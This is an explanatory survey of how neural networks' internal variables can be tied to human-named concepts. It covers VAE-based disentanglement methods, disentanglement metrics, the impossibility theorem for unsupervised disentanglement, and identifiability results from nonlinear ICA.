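# Tying a neural network's internal variables to human-named concepts

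## What does it mean for an internal variable to match a human concept?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers. Training determines how the network computes these numbers, and nobody assigns them a meaning. But some researchers build or train networks so that particular internal numbers stand for concepts, which are properties or categories that people name and can recognise in examples, such as "size", "bone spur" or "tax law". This work spans several fields, including representation learning (the study of how networks recode their inputs), explainable AI, and independent component analysis, an older branch of statistics that recovers separate signals from a mixture.

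In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) made the classic argument that a good internal code should separate the causes that produce the data. A photograph, for example, results from light sources, object shapes and surface materials acting together, and a shadow in it can look like the edge of an object that isn't there. They contrasted this goal with the more familiar one of training a network to ignore whatever is irrelevant to its task. Since it is hard to know in advance what will be relevant to the next task, they preferred to separate as many causes as possible and discard as little information as possible. They wrote less about names, but they mention the idea that people have words for certain categories because the data really do fall into clusters there, which brains discovered and cultures passed on. If that is right, a network that finds the clusters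 will also find many of the named concepts; otherwise, someone has to supply the concepts.

People want internal variables to match human concepts for practical reasons, most simply to read what a model represents. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give the example of a red sports car that a classifier tags as "positive". A map of the most influential pixels highlights the car but doesn't show whether the classifier responded to the car, its redness or its sportiness. Separate variables for those concepts could show which. They would also let a person correct the model by resetting a wrong value for "red" and having the network recompute its output. The most ambitious hope is that people could read internal variables to learn things they cannot check for themselves. This would fail if there were an ontology mismatch, meaning that the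 model's categories differed from human ones.

### From pictures to latent variables

Researchers like to use sets of computer-drawn pictures, each showing one coloured shape on a plain background. The shapes differ in size, colour and position, and the drawing program records every setting. The best known set, dSprites, has three white shapes in 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 positions along each axis, or 737,280 combinations. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) added a version with random colours. Such sets are still in use. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) built part of a new benchmark from moving versions of dSprites and a similar set, 3D Shapes.

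Size, colour and position are the factors of variation here, the underlying properties that differ from one picture to the next. Locatello and colleagues describe the usual assumption that some process first draws values for the factors, $z$, from a distribution $P(z)$, and then produces a picture $x$ from $P(x|z)$. The network receives only $x$, and its encoder attempts to reverse the process by computing a short list of numbers, often ten, from thousands of pixel values. Each of those numbers is a latent variable, and its place in the list is a coordinate. "Latent variable" also refers to the hidden quantities that supposedly generated the picture, and the encoder's numbers are not guaranteed to match them.

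Most of the early attempts to make them agree used the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. For each latent variable, a VAE's encoder computes a bell curve with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, rather than a single value. The model draws a value from each curve and hands the values to a decoder, a second network that tries to redraw the picture. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

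$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

The first term measures reconstruction and is high when the decoder gives the original picture a high probability. The second term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's curves $q(z|x)$ depart from a prior $p(z)$ that the designer picks beforehand. In Kingma and Welling's example, each latent variable independently follows a standard bell curve (mean 0, spread 1) under the prior. Such a prior is called factorised because it is the product of one distribution per variable.

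The divergence penalizes latent variables for carrying information about the picture. For a single variable with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$. A variable with mean 0 and spread 1 for every picture has no penalty, but it gives the decoder no information. A variable that takes mean 2 and spread 0.1 for a large square adds a penalty of about 3.8 nats on that picture (a nat is a unit of information, roughly 1.44 bits), which lowers the total loss only if the redrawn picture improves by more than that. A popular variant, the β-VAE, multiplies the penalty by a number β greater than 1. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the average penalty into three parts: the information the code carries about which picture it came from, the statistical dependence among the latent variables, and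 the departure of each variable from its own prior. They credited the β-VAE's successes to the penalty on dependence.

The β-VAE objective has no term for size, colour or position. If a β-VAE learns a size variable, it does so because of the designer's choices and the structure of the pictures. Locatello and colleagues proved that without such help the learning problem has no unique solution.

### Separation, naming and use

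Suppose one latent variable in a trained VAE rises whenever the shape gets bigger. Calling it "the size variable" combines three claims, and some can be true when others are false. Separation means that the variable follows size and no other factor, and that no other latent variable encodes size. Naming means that people have a word for the factor it follows. Use means that the network's output depends on the variable.

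Researchers usually call a representation disentangled when it separates factors of variation, such as size, but they have never agreed on a definition. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, describe two versions. The first requires that changing a single coordinate correspond to changing a single factor, and the second requires that changing a single factor change a single coordinate. A code that stores size in two coordinates, both of which respond only to size, satisfies the first version but violates the second. Barami and colleagues use a looser definition that accepts this code, since it allows each factor to have either its own coordinate or its own group of coordinates.

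Separation is always relative to a list of factors, and the list is partly a choice. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an electrical circuit with a resistor. An engineer can measure and name the surrounding temperature, the resistance, the current and the voltage. But resistance follows from temperature, and voltage follows from current and resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely. A code with all four as coordinates and a code with just temperature and current both describe the circuit correctly, and no one can tell from the data alone which one a person wanted.

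A representation can separate the factors that produce an image without those factors matching concepts people can name. Marconato and colleagues give the example of the biological processes that make an apple look ripe. Most people have no concept of these processes, but they do have the concept of "redness", which isn't one of them. An encoder that gave each process its own coordinate would be perfectly disentangled, but a shopper couldn't interpret the coordinates. Whether a term is understandable also depends on the reader, since "intraepithelial" helps a doctor but means nothing to most patients.

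A latent variable can depend on a single factor and still be hard to recognise as the human concept. Marconato and colleagues picture a person with one knob for each factor and a display of the latent variables. The person turns the size knob, sees which number changes, and names that variable "size". Suppose the variable depends only on size but is 0.7 for small shapes, −1.2 for medium ones and 0.1 for large ones. The person would still struggle to see a size scale in it. For what they call alignment, Marconato and colleagues therefore require both this separation from other factors and a variable that moves in one direction, on average, as the factor increases. That seems a sensible minimum for ordered properties like size, but it fits less well with colour or shape, whose values have no obvious order.

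A network can represent concepts that people have names for without giving each concept its own variable. For example, one coordinate might hold size plus brightness and another size minus brightness. Half their sum is exactly the size and half their difference is exactly the brightness, but neither coordinate matches a single named concept.

A network may not use a variable even if it is cleanly separated and has a name. For example, a classifier that sorts squares from hearts may have an internal variable that encodes only colour, but if the final layer gives that variable a weight of zero, colour has no effect on the answer. A classifier could also base its whole decision on a blend such as 0.6 × size + 0.8 × horizontal position, which mixes two factors and has no name.

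Real networks also can contain information that they don't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. These models divide a picture into patches and keep separate internal values for each. In the final layers, a simple predictor can accurately read the count from the values for patches that contain objects, but those values no longer affect the model's answer. In the middle layers, the values for the same patches do affect the answer, but the count is hard to read from them.

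Researchers usually look for a concept inside a network with a probe, a small predictor trained to recover a labelled property from internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is present but, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses, does not show whether the model depends on it. Testing for dependence requires changing the model's internal values. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes one such test, amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. They removed the information a probe had found and measured the change in the model's behaviour. They found that how well a probe could recover a property was a poor guide to how much the task needed it.

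### Identifiability

Even an ideal encoder leaves some details open. It may put colour first and size second, or the reverse, and it may measure size from 0 to 1 or from 0 to −10. None of this prevents a person from finding the size coordinate and naming it. Joshi and colleagues give the standard way of setting such differences aside. Let $g$ be the process that turns factors $z$ into a picture and $f$ the encoder, so that $f(g(z))$ gives the latent values as a function of the true factors. The encoder identifies the factors up to reordering and rescaling if

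$$f(g(z)) = PDz,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that stretches, shrinks or flips each factor separately and $P$ is a permutation matrix that reorders them. For factors (size, brightness, position), an encoder with the output (2 × brightness, −size, 0.5 × position) passes. The encoder that mixes size plus brightness with size minus brightness fails, even though it loses no information. Weaker standards exist. One lets each coordinate bend its factor by a smooth invertible function, and another tolerates any invertible linear mixture, which is too loose for naming single coordinates.

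Researchers call the variables identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions force every solution into the permitted form. This must hold for every solution because a researcher who has only the data cannot tell an encoder that found the right variables by luck from one that fits the data equally well but mixes them.

Even identifiable coordinates still have to be named. Barami and colleagues describe matching coordinates to named factors as slow manual work done after training, and they offer two ways to automate it. The first is to train a predictor for each labelled factor and check which coordinates it relies on. The second is to swap coordinates between two samples, decode the results, and have another model judge what changed. For video, they use a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to propose the factors and judge the changes. This saves labour, but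 the names then come from that model's vocabulary.

### Two scores for separation

To measure separation, researchers compare the learned coordinates with the recorded factors. Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap. Mutual information, $I$, is the number of nats by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and entropy, $H$, is the uncertainty there was to begin with. For each factor $v_k$, the score takes the coordinate that shares most information with it, subtracts the information that the runner-up shares, and divides by the factor's entropy:

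$$\frac{I_{\text{best}}(v_k) - I_{\text{next}}(v_k)}{H(v_k)}.$$

The final score is the average gap over all factors, and it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose colour has an entropy of 1.5 nats, which is about as uncertain as a choice among four or five equally likely colours. The coordinate most informative about colour shares 1.2 nats with it, and the next most informative shares 0.3. The gap for colour is then (1.2 − 0.3) / 1.5 = 0.6. If size had a gap of 0.2, the score for the two factors would be 0.4.

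The subtraction is meant to detect mixing. If two coordinates each shared 0.9 nats with colour, the gap would be zero, however much the two revealed jointly. But the gap can also be zero because a code stores colour cleanly in two places, or because it carries no information at all. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) shows, for a simplified linear model, that the gap shrinks towards zero as the latent variables stop carrying information. The gap is also an estimate, which *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) computes from 10,000 pictures by sorting each coordinate's values into 20 bins.

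Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, took another route, now known as DCI after its three parts: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They train a predictor to recover each factor from the code and record how heavily it relies on each coordinate. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of coordinate $i$'s importance that goes to factor $j$, with $K$ factors in all. The coordinate's disentanglement score is

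$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}.$$

A coordinate that helps to predict only one factor scores 1, and a coordinate that helps equally with all of them scores 0. If the factors are size, colour and position, a coordinate whose importance is 90% for size and 10% for colour scores about 0.70. Removing position from the list lowers that score to 0.53, even though the coordinate hasn't changed. The overall score is the average of the coordinates' scores, weighted by their importance.

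Completeness applies the same calculation in the other direction. It measures how few coordinates each factor needs, so the code that stores colour twice does well on disentanglement and badly on completeness. Informativeness is the predictor's accuracy. The choice of predictor can change the scores considerably. On computer-drawn pictures of a teapot, Eastwood and Williams gave the same code from an ordinary VAE a disentanglement score of 0.67 with a linear predictor and 0.86 with a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

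Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, connected these scores to identifiability. If all three are perfect, the code has as many coordinates as there are factors, and the importance measure meets certain conditions, then the code identifies the factors up to reordering and an invertible change of scale in each coordinate. Perfect disentanglement alone guarantees far less. Joshi and colleagues tested the scores on hand-built codes and found that disentanglement stayed perfect after they dropped nine of ten factors. The formula measures only whether each coordinate represents a single factor, so factors that no coordinate represents don't affect the score.

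Neither score measures what happens when a variable is changed. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested such changes in two small language models, using sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal state as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given input. Disentanglement was high, with most features following one concept, but completeness was low, and it generally took about ten features to capture a concept fully. They then turned up the feature that best matched each concept and used probes on the last layer to measure the effects on that concept and the others. The intended effect, divided by the summed effects on the other concepts, averaged between 0.25 and 0.84 depending on the model, the autoencoder and the training data. A ratio below 1 means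 that the side effects together were larger than the intended effect, although each one may have been much smaller. Features that appeared to be cleanly separated by concept therefore still affected other concepts when turned up.

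## Can a model find the right variables from unlabelled data?

Between 2016 and 2018, several research groups tried to get neural networks to discover factors such as size and position from pictures alone. Labels cost money, and as Kim and Mnih (2018) argued in *Disentangling by Factorising*, people may label inconsistently or leave out factors they find hard to identify. Some of the ideas came from neuroscience. *Early Visual Concept Learning* (2016) proposed training a VAE under pressures like those on human infants, including one towards less redundant, statistically independent variables.

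Two quantities are statistically independent if knowing one doesn't help you guess the other. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), who introduced the β-VAE, gave the example of a program that picks an object's shape, colour and size separately. Such a program can draw a small green apple, a small red one or a big green one, and knowing an apple's colour doesn't help you guess its size. The hope was that, conversely, if a network found independent variables from which it could redraw the pictures, those variables would be the factors the program had picked, here shape, colour and size.

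Early results looked very good. Higgins and colleagues scored their models on dSprites by encoding pairs of pictures that shared one factor, such as size, and differed at random in the others. They averaged the differences between the paired codes and trained a linear classifier to predict the shared factor from this average. The classifier was right 99.23% of the time with codes from a β-VAE with β = 4 and 61.58% of the time with codes from an ordinary VAE. On pictures of chairs, a β-VAE learned separate variables for viewing angle, width and leg style. It could also generate an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination that the training pictures didn't include.

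Some of this success came from a lenient score. Kim and Mnih trained a β-VAE that had variables for size, horizontal position and vertical position but did not encode rotation, and it still scored 100%. When those three factors varied, the classifier could identify rotation as the shared factor by elimination.

Higgins and colleagues also cautioned that independent variables need not be disentangled, and that alignment with factors people find intuitive is "not guaranteed", although they found it very common in practice. They also had to choose β carefully, because the variables came out mixed if it was too low or too high. They recommended choosing it using some labels or, without labels, by changing one variable at a time and looking at the decoded pictures. In both cases, a person who already knows what size and rotation look like helps select the model.

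### Training for independence

The methods that followed tried to encourage independence more directly. For a single picture $x$, the encoder outputs a distribution $q(z|x)$. Averaging over all the pictures gives $q(z)$, the distribution of codes across the whole data set, and this is the distribution that should have independent coordinates. As Kim and Mnih pointed out, the β-VAE's larger penalty falls on the information in the code as well as on dependence, which is why its redrawn pictures become blurry as β rises. Their FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts a separate penalty for dependence alone,

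$$\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ sets its strength. The divergence in this expression is the total correlation. It is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent.

Computing the total correlation directly would take a pass through the whole data set for every code, so FactorVAE estimates it by shuffling each coordinate separately among the pictures in a batch. A shuffled code may combine one picture's first value with another picture's second value. This removes any dependence between coordinates but leaves the distribution of each one unchanged. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones. If it gives a code the probability $D(z)$ of being real, the average of $\log\frac{D(z)}{1-D(z)}$ over real codes estimates the total correlation. When the discriminator can only guess, $D(z)$ is one half and the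 estimate is zero.

Chen and colleagues arrived at the same penalty independently. Their β-TCVAE estimates it with a weighted formula over each batch and needs no second network. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, used a simpler penalty. Their DIP-VAE computes the covariance matrix $C$ of the codes and subtracts

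$$\lambda_{od}\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2 + \lambda_d\sum_i (C_{ii}-1)^2,$$

which pushes the covariance between different coordinates towards 0 and the variance of each coordinate towards 1. One version, DIP-VAE-I, applies this to the means that the encoder computes, and another, DIP-VAE-II, applies it to the values that the model samples around those means. Zero covariance is a weaker condition than independence. For example, a bell-curve variable with mean 0 has no covariance with its own square, which depends on it completely.

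In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), Burgess, Higgins and colleagues explained the β-VAE differently, as limiting how much information the code can carry. When the limit is low, the network should encode the factor that most improves the redrawn picture. They therefore proposed raising the limit gradually during training, so that the network could learn one factor at a time. Researchers who later compared methods called this one AnnealedVAE.

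Kim and Mnih compared FactorVAE with the β-VAE on dSprites, using a stricter score that a model can't pass by elimination. At about the same reconstruction error, the best FactorVAE setting averaged 0.82 over ten runs, compared with 0.73 for the best β-VAE setting. Both methods found size and position but had trouble with rotation and shape. Kim and Mnih warned that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for separating the factors, since a code that ignores the picture has a total correlation of zero. That failure is easy to notice because the model can't reconstruct the picture. A more serious problem is that a code's variables can be fully independent and keep all the information, yet still mix every factor.

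### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues proved that this can always happen. Suppose there are at least two factors, $z = (z_1,\dots,z_d)$, and they are independent, with density $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$. According to their Theorem 1, there are then infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$, from the possible values of $z$ onto the same set of values, such that

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}\neq 0 \ \text{ for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } u, \qquad P(z\le u)=P(f(z)\le u)\ \text{ for all } u.$$

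The first condition means that every new variable $f_i(z)$ depends on every old one, so the two sets are completely entangled. The second means that the new variables have the same joint distribution as the old ones, so they are just as independent of one another.

The simplest case has two factors, say size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$, measured so that each follows a standard bell curve. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives

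$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad \hat z_2=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Apart from scale, the new variables are the difference and the sum of size and brightness. The joint density of the original pair is $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation preserves that distance, since $\hat z_1^2+\hat z_2^2 = z_1^2+z_2^2$, so the new pair has the same density, and its variables are also independent with variance 1. But each new variable mixes size and brightness. A shape with size 1 and brightness 1 has the new coordinates (0, 1.41), and raising only its size to 2 changes both coordinates, to (0.71, 2.12).

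The pictures don't change either. Let $G$ be the process that turns size and brightness into a picture. Let $\hat G$ be a process that takes $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$, rotates them back by 45 degrees and then applies $G$. Drawing $\hat z$ from the bell curves and running $\hat G$ produces every picture with the same probability as drawing $z$ and running $G$:

$$p(x)=\int p(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz=\int p(x|\hat z)\,p(\hat z)\,d\hat z.$$

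An encoder that recovers size and brightness is perfectly disentangled if $G$ made the pictures and completely entangled if $\hat G$ did. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even infinitely many pictures would not reveal which one did. Penalising total correlation doesn't help, because total correlation is zero for both codes. $\hat G$ is also not too complicated for a network to learn, because the first layer of a typical decoder already multiplies the code by a matrix, and that matrix can include the rotation without any extra parameters.

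Bell curves are special in being round. If size and brightness were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the possible pairs would fill a square, and the corners of the rotated square would stick out of the original one. The proof deals with this by converting every variable to a bell curve first. The function $g$ replaces each value with the fraction of the distribution that lies below it, $g_i(v)=P(z_i\le v_i)$, and $h$ replaces that fraction with the value at the same point of a standard bell curve. An orthogonal matrix $A$ with no zero entries then rotates (or reflects) the result, and the first two steps run backwards:

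$$f = g^{-1}\circ h^{-1}\circ A\circ h\circ g.$$

A shape with size 0.84 and brightness 0.5 on the even scales has values of about 0.99 and 0 on the bell curves. The 45-degree rotation turns these into 0.70 and 0.70, and converting back gives 0.76 and 0.76. If the size rises to 0.98 while the brightness stays at 0.5, both new values rise to 0.93. The new pairs still fill the square evenly. With two factors, any angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees works equally well, so there are infinitely many such functions.

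### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that the factors are independent and have a density, which means they vary continuously. As stated, it doesn't cover a factor like shape, which has three values in dSprites. It also doesn't cover factors that depend on each other, although Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result to hold for them. These gaps give little reason for optimism, since dependent factors are usually harder to separate.

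A more important limit is that the theorem covers "arbitrary" data generators, while real ones may have structure that $G$ has and $\hat G$ lacks. Locatello and colleagues acknowledged this, concluding that learning needs inductive biases both in the model, so that training settles on a particular solution, and in the data, so that this solution is the true one. Specialists in nonlinear independent component analysis had known a similar result since 1999. Later work such as *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) and *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) makes the variables identifiable again by assuming more about how the factors produce the data.

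VAEs already have one such bias, which may help to explain why β-VAEs so often lined up with size and position. Their encoders usually compute a separate bell curve for each latent variable, so they can't represent correlations between the variables' errors. Suppose a picture leaves an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 0.1 in size and 0.5 in brightness, with uncorrelated errors. After a 45-degree rotation, the errors in the new variables have a correlation of −0.92. The best pair of separate curves then gives an objective about 0.96 nats lower for that picture than the unrotated code does, so training will tend towards the unrotated code. If the two uncertainties were equal, the rotation wouldn't change the objective. The bias is towards variables with uncorrelated errors, and there is no general reason for those to be the ones that people name.

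According to *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025), building in suitable biases has since become a central challenge of the field, but the theorem gives no guidance on which ones to choose. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) compared some candidates in networks that model atoms. It tested how well a linear predictor could read a structure's geometry after information about its chemical composition was removed. The training task mattered more than whether the architecture had geometric symmetries built in. This setting is easier than the theorem's, because the researchers knew both factors in advance and the training task provided supervision.

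### Twelve thousand models

Since real data might have helpful structure, Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the existing methods worked in practice. They trained the β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE on seven data sets. Four were existing sets of shapes, cars, toys and simple 3D scenes. The other three were variants of dSprites with random colours, with noise, or with patches of Munch's painting *The Scream* in the background. They ran each method on each data set at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength. A seed sets the network's starting weights and the random draws during training. This produced 12,600 models, all with the same architecture and ten latent variables, and they rated each one with six disentanglement scores.

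The penalties reduced correlation as intended, but only in the codes that the model samples during training. People who use a VAE's code normally take the means instead, and most methods left the means correlated. On the coloured version of dSprites, stronger penalties generally made the means more correlated. DIP-VAE-I was the exception, as one would expect, because it penalises the covariance of the means themselves. Sampled values can be almost uncorrelated even when their means are perfectly correlated. Suppose two variables both have a mean of 0.1 for half of the pictures and −0.1 for the other half. If the model adds separate noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each variable, the correlation between the sampled values is only about 0.01.

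The choice of method mattered less than the literature had implied. On average, the objective a model used explained 37% of the variance in scores. The objective and penalty strength together explained 59%, and Locatello and colleagues attributed the rest to the random seed. No method was consistently best, and a lucky run with a bad penalty strength often beat an unlucky run with a good one. Chen and colleagues had described the β-TCVAE as fairly robust to its random starting point, but they had tested it on only two data sets.

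Seeds would matter less if researchers could tell which runs had worked. They can do this with the scores, but the scores require labels, which these methods were meant to do without. Locatello and colleagues checked whether quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error or estimated total correlation, could identify the disentangled models. They found some correlations but no consistent pattern. Choosing the model with the best reconstructions may even backfire, because Higgins and colleagues found that these often came from entangled codes.

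Another possibility was to find good settings on a labelled data set and reuse them elsewhere. Locatello and colleagues tested this by picking the method and penalty strength that did best for one random seed, training with a different seed, and comparing the result with a randomly chosen model. The table gives the share of 10,000 trials in which the chosen settings did at least as well as the random choice.

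| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Ties count as successes here, so even guessing would score slightly above 50%. Settings chosen on one data set with one score were thus barely better than a guess on another data set with another score. The 80.7% is respectable, but getting it requires labels for the data set in question. Even with good settings, a researcher doesn't know which of several runs to keep. The 2020 commentary mentions a heuristic based on stability that needs no labels, and later studies examined how much a small number of labels would help.

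*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* extended the experiment to more than 14,000 models and an eighth data set with images of a real robot arm, and reached the same conclusions. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) trained every model with ten seeds and found that the codes still differed markedly between seeds. For each family of models, it reports the seed with the lowest reconstruction error, and acknowledges that this gives a best case rather than an expected one. Given the earlier findings on reconstruction error, that seed may not even be the best one for disentanglement.

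The 37% figure deserves caution because it depends on the range of settings in the study. Locatello and colleagues fixed six penalty strengths for each method in advance, to avoid favouring any method, and noted that some methods might have done better with other values. A wider range would probably have given the penalty strength a larger share. The finding that nobody could pick out the good runs without labels doesn't depend on the exact split.

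### Does disentanglement help with later tasks?

People wanted disentangled codes partly because they expected models using them to need fewer examples for later tasks. If one coordinate represents size, a classifier that needs only size can ignore the rest. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training predictors to recover the true factors from each model's code. They divided the accuracy after 100 labelled examples by the accuracy after 10,000. If a code lets predictors learn well from few examples, this ratio should be close to 1.

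Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. This held for boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and should benefit from separation because each split uses a single coordinate. A linear predictor has less to gain because it can undo a rotation like the one in the theorem. Accuracy itself rose with most of the disentanglement scores on the dSprites variants and to some extent on the 3D scenes, but not on the other data sets. The reason for the rise is unclear, because some of the scores may also be higher for codes that contain more information about the factors, which would raise accuracy whether or not those codes separated them.

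Locatello and colleagues urged caution about this result. Their models had mostly failed to disentangle reliably, so the experiment provided little evidence about codes that do separate the factors, such as those from models trained with labels. They tested only one kind of task, on data sets they called toy-like, and didn't examine interpretability or fairness. They wanted the field to provide concrete evidence of a benefit. Earlier projects had used β-VAEs successfully, but nobody had shown that disentanglement was the reason.

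By 2020, the commentary could already cite some of that evidence, from studies that had found disentanglement useful for fair predictions, for abstract visual puzzles and on data from real robots. Locatello was an author of several of them. But Dittadi (2022), in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, still complained that researchers rarely tested generalisation in later tasks thoroughly and worked largely with toy data. He studied the question with simulated and real robots.

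The most demanding version of the claim concerns new combinations. If a model's code keeps colour and shape apart, a model that can tell red berries from green ones of one shape should also be able to do so for any other shape. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) describes the studies that tested such claims, including Dittadi's, as often giving "mixed or limited evidence". Separation may also result partly from the task and the data. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) found that training on data with more colours made models' codes for predicting shape more disentangled and their codes for predicting colour less so.

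*Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from separating variables. A network learned many labelled tasks at once through a layer whose units compete to respond, and the layer came to represent each underlying factor separately. Classifiers trained on that layer's output generalised better than classifiers trained on the original, mixed input. This supports the claim that separated variables are useful, but because the separation came from labelled tasks, it does not support the older hope that a network can find them in unlabelled data.

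## Which assumptions about the data can stand in for labels?

The impossibility theorem has an older counterpart in independent component analysis (ICA). *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard example of a cocktail party, where several people talk at once and several microphones each record a blend of the voices. The task is to recover each voice from the recordings alone.

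In the linear version of this problem, each microphone adds up the voices with fixed weights, so the recordings are $x = As$, where $s$ holds the voices and $A$ the unknown weights. If the voices are statistically independent and at most one follows a bell curve, the recordings determine them up to order and scale. The limit on bell curves is needed because independent bell-curve signals can stay independent when rotated, which other signals generally don't. For example, if two independent signals vary evenly between −1 and 1, their sum can be close to 2 only when both are close to 1, and then their difference is close to 0. The sum and difference are therefore dependent, so a method that looks for independent outputs will reject them.

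Pictures rarely depend on their factors in such a simple way. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that the guarantee fails for a general nonlinear process $x = f(s)$. One counterexample, the Darmois construction, turns any data into independent variables. In a table of people's heights and weights, the first new variable is each person's height percentile, and the second is their weight percentile among people of the same height. These are independent because the weight percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100 at every height. Starting with weight gives a different independent pair. The construction works even if the true factors were dependent.

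Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, distinguish two ways to make the factors identifiable. Researchers can assume more about how the factors vary, often using side information, or they can restrict the function $f$ that turns factors into data.

### An observed variable that shifts the factors

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, took the first route. They assumed that each data point comes with another observed variable $u$, such as a time or a class label, an idea that *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) had proposed in general form. The factors need to be independent only for a given value of $u$:

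$$p(z|u)=\prod_i p(z_i|u).$$

The factors' distributions must also change enough with $u$. Suppose size and brightness follow bell curves centred at 0 in two batches of pictures. Their variances are 4 and 1 in the first batch, and 1 and 4 in the second. After the 45-degree rotation from the impossibility theorem, the new variables have a correlation of 0.6 in the first batch and −0.6 in the second. Pooling the batches cancels these correlations, but a model that receives $u$ can rule out the rotated variables because they are dependent within each batch.

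Ruling out all other mixtures, including nonlinear ones, takes more batches. The theorem assumes that each factor's distribution belongs to the exponential family, a broad class that includes bell curves, and has $k$ parameters that vary with $u$. With $n$ factors, it requires $nk+1$ values of $u$ at which the parameters differ in sufficiently varied ways. Five bell-curve factors with changing means and variances would need 11 values of $u$. Under some further conditions, the data then determine each factor up to reordering and an invertible change of scale.

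The identifiable VAE applies this by replacing the fixed prior $p(z)$ with a learned $p(z|u)$. Khemakhem and colleagues tested it on simulated data with five factors and 40 time segments. Its latent variables had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true factors, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover them. The simulated data satisfied the method's assumptions, so this result confirms that the method works when they hold.

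The guarantee fails if the factors follow bell curves and $u$ changes only their means, because rotated variables then stay independent in every batch. It can also fail if the factors are still dependent for a given $u$. If $u$ distinguishes dogs from cats, for example, size and coat colour may be related among the dogs because both depend on breed. Even when the assumptions hold, the identifiable VAE needs further conditions to reach the right answer, according to *I Don't Need u* (2021). These include infinite data, an infinitely flexible model and training that finds the global optimum. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew their claim that the theorem covers discrete observations after finding an error in the proof.

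### Sparse change over time

In video, the previous frame can serve as side information, and pairs of related still pictures can be used similarly. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) presents evidence that changes in natural scenes are sparse, meaning that most factors barely change between frames and a few change a lot. Its model, SlowVAE, assumes this pattern, which makes the factors identifiable up to order and sign. The rotated variables don't fit the pattern, because a change in size alone alters both of them. The assumption is doubtful when factors change together, as when an object approaches the camera and both grows and moves down the picture. In experiments, disentanglement scores rose even on data that violated the assumptions, so the identifiability theorem can't fully explain the model's success.

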